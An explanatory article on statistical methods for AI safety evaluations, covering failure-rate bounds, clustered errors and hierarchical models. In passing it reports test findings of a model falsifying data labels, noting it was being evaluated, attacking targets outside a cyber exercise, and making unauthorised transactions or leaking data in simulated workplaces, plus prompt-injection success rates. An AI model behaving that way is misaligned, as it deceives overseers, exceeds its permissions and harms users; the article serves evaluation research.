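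Detecting a change in the rate of a rare failure requires a large test. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, if the two sets of results are independent. With 520 prompts per model, the chance is 23%.

Sometimes test results don't support a single verdict on whether a newer model is safer. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, rarely refused harmless ones, and did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra received fewer flags overall than Sol but more for searching for credentials. The verdict then depends on how much weight each kind of failure deserves, and an average over the tests would hide that choice of weights.

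### No user group is badly served

An overall average can't support a claim about every group. If the model fails half the time for a group that makes up 2% of users, that group adds only one percentage point to the overall failure rate.

If an evaluator reports the worst group instead of the average, the observed failure rate will be noisy and tend to be too high. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 groups with 100 prompts each, and the true failure rate is 5% in all of them. The highest of the 20 observed rates will be 9.4% on average. Picking the top model in a ranking causes the same problem. In simulations based on a public leaderboard, *The Leaderboard Lottery* found that the top-ranked model was truly the best at most 58% of the time. Separate confidence intervals for each model or group don't correct for picking the extreme one.

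A threshold fixed in advance avoids this problem. Suppose a group passes only if the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is below 5%, and the evaluator certifies the model only if every group passes. A group with a true failure rate of 5% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing, however many other groups there are. The evaluator therefore has at most a 5% chance of certifying a model that has such a group.

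However, good models may fail the test. With 59 prompts per group, a group passes only if it has no failures. If the true failure rate is 1% everywhere, each group has a 55% chance of passing, and all 20 almost never pass. With 300 prompts per group, each group can have up to eight failures, and the same model passes about 93% of the time, but this takes 6,000 prompts instead of 1,180.

Someone also has to choose the groups. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a user is under 18 or writes in English, define 1,024 combinations. A developer could use groups broad enough to hide a failure, and a critic could search narrow groups until one looks bad by chance. Kaur recommends publicly registering the categories of harm and the decision rule before testing, and evaluators could do the same for user groups. An evaluator who unexpectedly finds bad results for a group can retest that group on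 new prompts.

OpenAI does report some results for users under 18. It scored Astra on six categories of difficult conversation with them, including eating disorders and self-harm, and Astra did better than Sol in all six. Because OpenAI chose difficult cases, these scores can't show how often teenagers receive bad answers in ordinary use.

### A catastrophic failure is rarer than some rate

If a failure has probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

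$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n after n trials without a failure. For 520 trials, the exact bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

Kaur uses this arithmetic to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether. The 520 is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts. A clean result on it can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on the rate in question.

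| Failure rate to rule out | Chance of no failures in 520 trials | How strongly a clean result favours half that rate | Trials needed to cut the chance of a clean result to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 1.3 to 1 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 1.03 to 1 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 1.003 to 1 | about 300,000 |

The third column is a likelihood ratio, the probability of a clean result at half the stated failure rate divided by its probability at the full rate. A clean result is 13.7 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but almost equally likely at one failure in 200,000 and one in 100,000. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. If no developer can run more than 100,000 independent trials, some claims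 will need evidence other than clean benchmark results.

Kaur also concludes that, at a failure rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure, on a logarithmic scale. Both results favour the safer hypothesis, so this does not mean that a clean result would outweigh a failure. One failure in 520 trials is still evidence for a rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1%, because the lower rate predicts between two and three failures and the higher rate predicts about five.

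All these figures assume independent trials. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If each template has m prompts and results within a template have correlation ρ, a standard approximation for the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose the 520 prompts are 26 versions of each of 20 templates.

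| Correlation within a template | Effective number of trials | Approximate upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 149 | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 39 | 7.5% |
| 1 | 20 | 14% |

Kaur warns that this substitution is only a rough guide and recommends fitting a statistical model that allows for the correlation. But the evaluator can't estimate the correlation from a clean result, because every outcome is the same, and has to use other data, such as results from an earlier model that sometimes failed.

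The bound also covers only failures that the judge detects, on prompts like those in the test, from a model that behaves as it would in real use. If the judge catches 80% of harmful responses, the bound rises from 0.57% to 0.72%. OpenAI's system card includes a test by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. At that rate, a test of 520 runs would have a 41% chance of finding no falsified labels. The assumption that a model behaves as it would in real use is especially doubtful for recent models. Apollo thinks that low rates in its tests provide little evidence either way, partly because Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did.

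A test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones can provide more evidence than a larger test. Suppose a team of experts would succeed in provoking a dangerous behaviour 90% of the time if a model were unsafe and 10% of the time if it were acceptably safe. An unsuccessful attempt is then nine times as likely if the model is acceptably safe. It would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. If the team would succeed against 85% of acceptably safe models, an unsuccessful attempt is only 1.5 times as likely if the model is acceptably safe. To estimate the 90% figure, the team needs to try its methods on a model known to have the dangerous behaviour. If an expert adapts 100 prompts during one campaign, they count as one trial because each prompt depends on the earlier answers.

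### A safeguard or mechanism works on every input

An average can't establish that a safeguard always works, and a single exception refutes that claim. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, this fell to 2 of 500 runs. The instruction was very effective on average, but the two remaining cases show that it doesn't always work.

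A safeguard can also help overall without helping against every kind of failure. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces with and without a policy requiring it to ask the user before certain actions.

| Outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 4.3% | 4.5% |
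| Service disruption | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The policy reduced unauthorised transactions, but it didn't reduce data leaks. The increases in the last two rows are small enough that they could be noise. Even so, the results support a claim about transactions better than a claim that the policy makes Astra safer in every respect.

Evaluators who can't test every input can report the worst result they found and how hard they looked. OpenAI does this for attackers that adapt over a conversation. The model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it withstands all n, and OpenAI plots the pass rate against n. In OpenAI's internal tests of instructions hidden in documents or web pages, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts and Sol resisted 96.23%. On a separate set of 1,810 attacks that the security company Gray Swan selected, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and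 27.0% for Sol. The two tests used different attacks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a reader who saw only the 99.79% might badly underestimate what a persistent attacker could do.

Random testing can support a weaker claim about a mechanism, such as a circuit or a steering vector. If a researcher measures a circuit's error on n randomly drawn prompts, they can be 95% confident, by the same argument as the rule of three, that no more than about 3/n of all prompts from that source have a larger error than the worst one tested. With 3,000 prompts, that is 0.1%. This bound is much more informative than a mean faithfulness of 87%, and it holds whatever the shape of the error distribution. It doesn't cover prompts from other sources, or an attacker who deliberately searches for prompts in the remaining 0.1%.

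Narrowing the claim can make it possible to check every case. A sentence template with two different names from a list of 100 has 9,900 versions, and it is feasible to run a small model on all of them. If the circuit works on every one, the claim is true for that template and list. We can claim that a steering vector always works only if the share of examples that move the wrong way is zero.

### Error bars for related prompts

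Claims based on sampled prompts need a measure of uncertainty, but many benchmarks don't provide one. According to the blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, only 16% of 445 papers on benchmarks ran any statistical test. When developers show error bars, they often don't label them. One of Anthropic's labels refers to resampling "within problems". If that means resampling only the repeated answers to each problem, the bars leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

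Whether that omission matters depends on what is being estimated. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Most safety claims concern the wider set, for which the paper's intervals are larger and some pairs of models that differ clearly on the benchmark do not differ clearly.

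Miller recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. Let sᵢ be the score on question i, s̄ the mean score, and n the number of questions. The clustered standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{\text{groups}}\ \sum_{i \neq j}(s_i - \bar{s})(s_j - \bar{s})}$$

where SE is the ordinary standard error and the inner sum runs over pairs of questions in the same group. If a model tends to do well on all the questions about one passage and badly on all those about another, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. Using Anthropic's models, Miller found that it grew by a factor of 3.05 on DROP, a reading test, 1.88 on a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages, and 1.10 on another reading test. With a factor of 3.05, 900 questions provide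 only about as much information as 97 independent ones.

The correction takes one line of code, but it needs many groups. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that both ordinary and clustered intervals were too narrow for small tests. CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual error bars when samples are large. When a model makes no mistakes, all the scores equal the mean, so both standard errors are zero, which wrongly implies certainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval as an alternative for independent questions. With no failures in 20 trials, the Wilson interval for the failure rate runs from 0% to 16%.

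In simulations of small tests with clustered questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters gave accurate intervals. The method had an advantage in the main simulations because the data came from the same statistical model it assumed. In further simulations with other assumptions about performance, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on real results. The standard deviation of a model's score across repeated draws was 2.7 points for 100 mathematics problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points for 100 problems from only 10 templates. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the right score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, which serves the same purpose as clustered standard errors, raised this to 85%. On a set of software tasks, intervals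 from resampling whole code repositories contained the right score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one, since a single repository contains no information about how repositories differ.

Qiu's remedy is to estimate the correlation from earlier results and widen the ordinary interval accordingly. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% for average success on these concentrated tests, but coverage fell as low as 76% for the chance of at least one success in 16 tries. An evaluator still designing a test can avoid much of the problem by using more templates with fewer versions of each.

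### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates all the groups together instead of averaging them into one figure or analysing each alone. In a simple version, the log-odds of failure in a group equal an overall level plus that group's deviation, and the model estimates how large the deviations tend to be. It pulls each group's estimate towards the overall level, and pulls hardest on the groups with the least data. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

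Suppose results from many groups indicate that failure rates are usually near 5%, and that this knowledge is worth as much as 60 prompts from each group. Two groups each have an observed failure rate of 20%:

| Prompts in the group | Failures | Observed rate | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% | 8.8% |
| 2,000 | 400 | 20% | 19.6% |

Partial pooling counteracts the exaggeration that comes from picking the worst of many noisy rates. But if the small group really has a failure rate of 20%, the pooled estimate of 8.8% hides a serious problem. An evaluator who wants to claim that no group is badly served should therefore report the upper end of each group's interval and collect more data where it is high.

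*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents free software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models. The software handles questions within topics, topics within domains, and repeated attempts at each question. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Users have to choose the model's structure and starting assumptions, called priors, and check that the fitting procedure has settled on an answer. With few groups, the data can't show precisely how much the groups differ, so the priors largely determine how strongly the model pulls their estimates together.

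*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with three simpler methods. On tests of AI agents, the hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning changed a quarter as much with the amount of data as estimates from resampling whole groups. This is evidence that the hierarchical estimates are stable, but they can still be wrong if the model's assumptions are wrong. NIST obtained narrower intervals from hierarchical models, using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. It cautions that this gain depends on extra assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

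These statistical models can also separate kinds of variation that an average combines. NIST found that a set of language models scored about 83% on two tasks, table reading and logical fallacies. Results varied more from question to question on the table task and more between repeated attempts at the same question on the fallacy task. If these were safety tests, evaluators would need to find the questions the models do badly on in the table task, while repeated attempts would be more likely to turn a pass into a failure on the fallacy task.

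Hierarchical models usually work in log-odds, so converting their output to probabilities needs care. Suppose the log-odds of failure across prompts follow a normal distribution with mean −4 and standard deviation 2. The median prompt then has a failure rate of 1.8%, but the average failure rate is 6.8%, because a minority of prompts fail much more often. A developer who converted only the model's central estimate would understate expected failures almost fourfold. Averaging the predicted failure probabilities over the mix of prompts expected in deployment gives the right figure.
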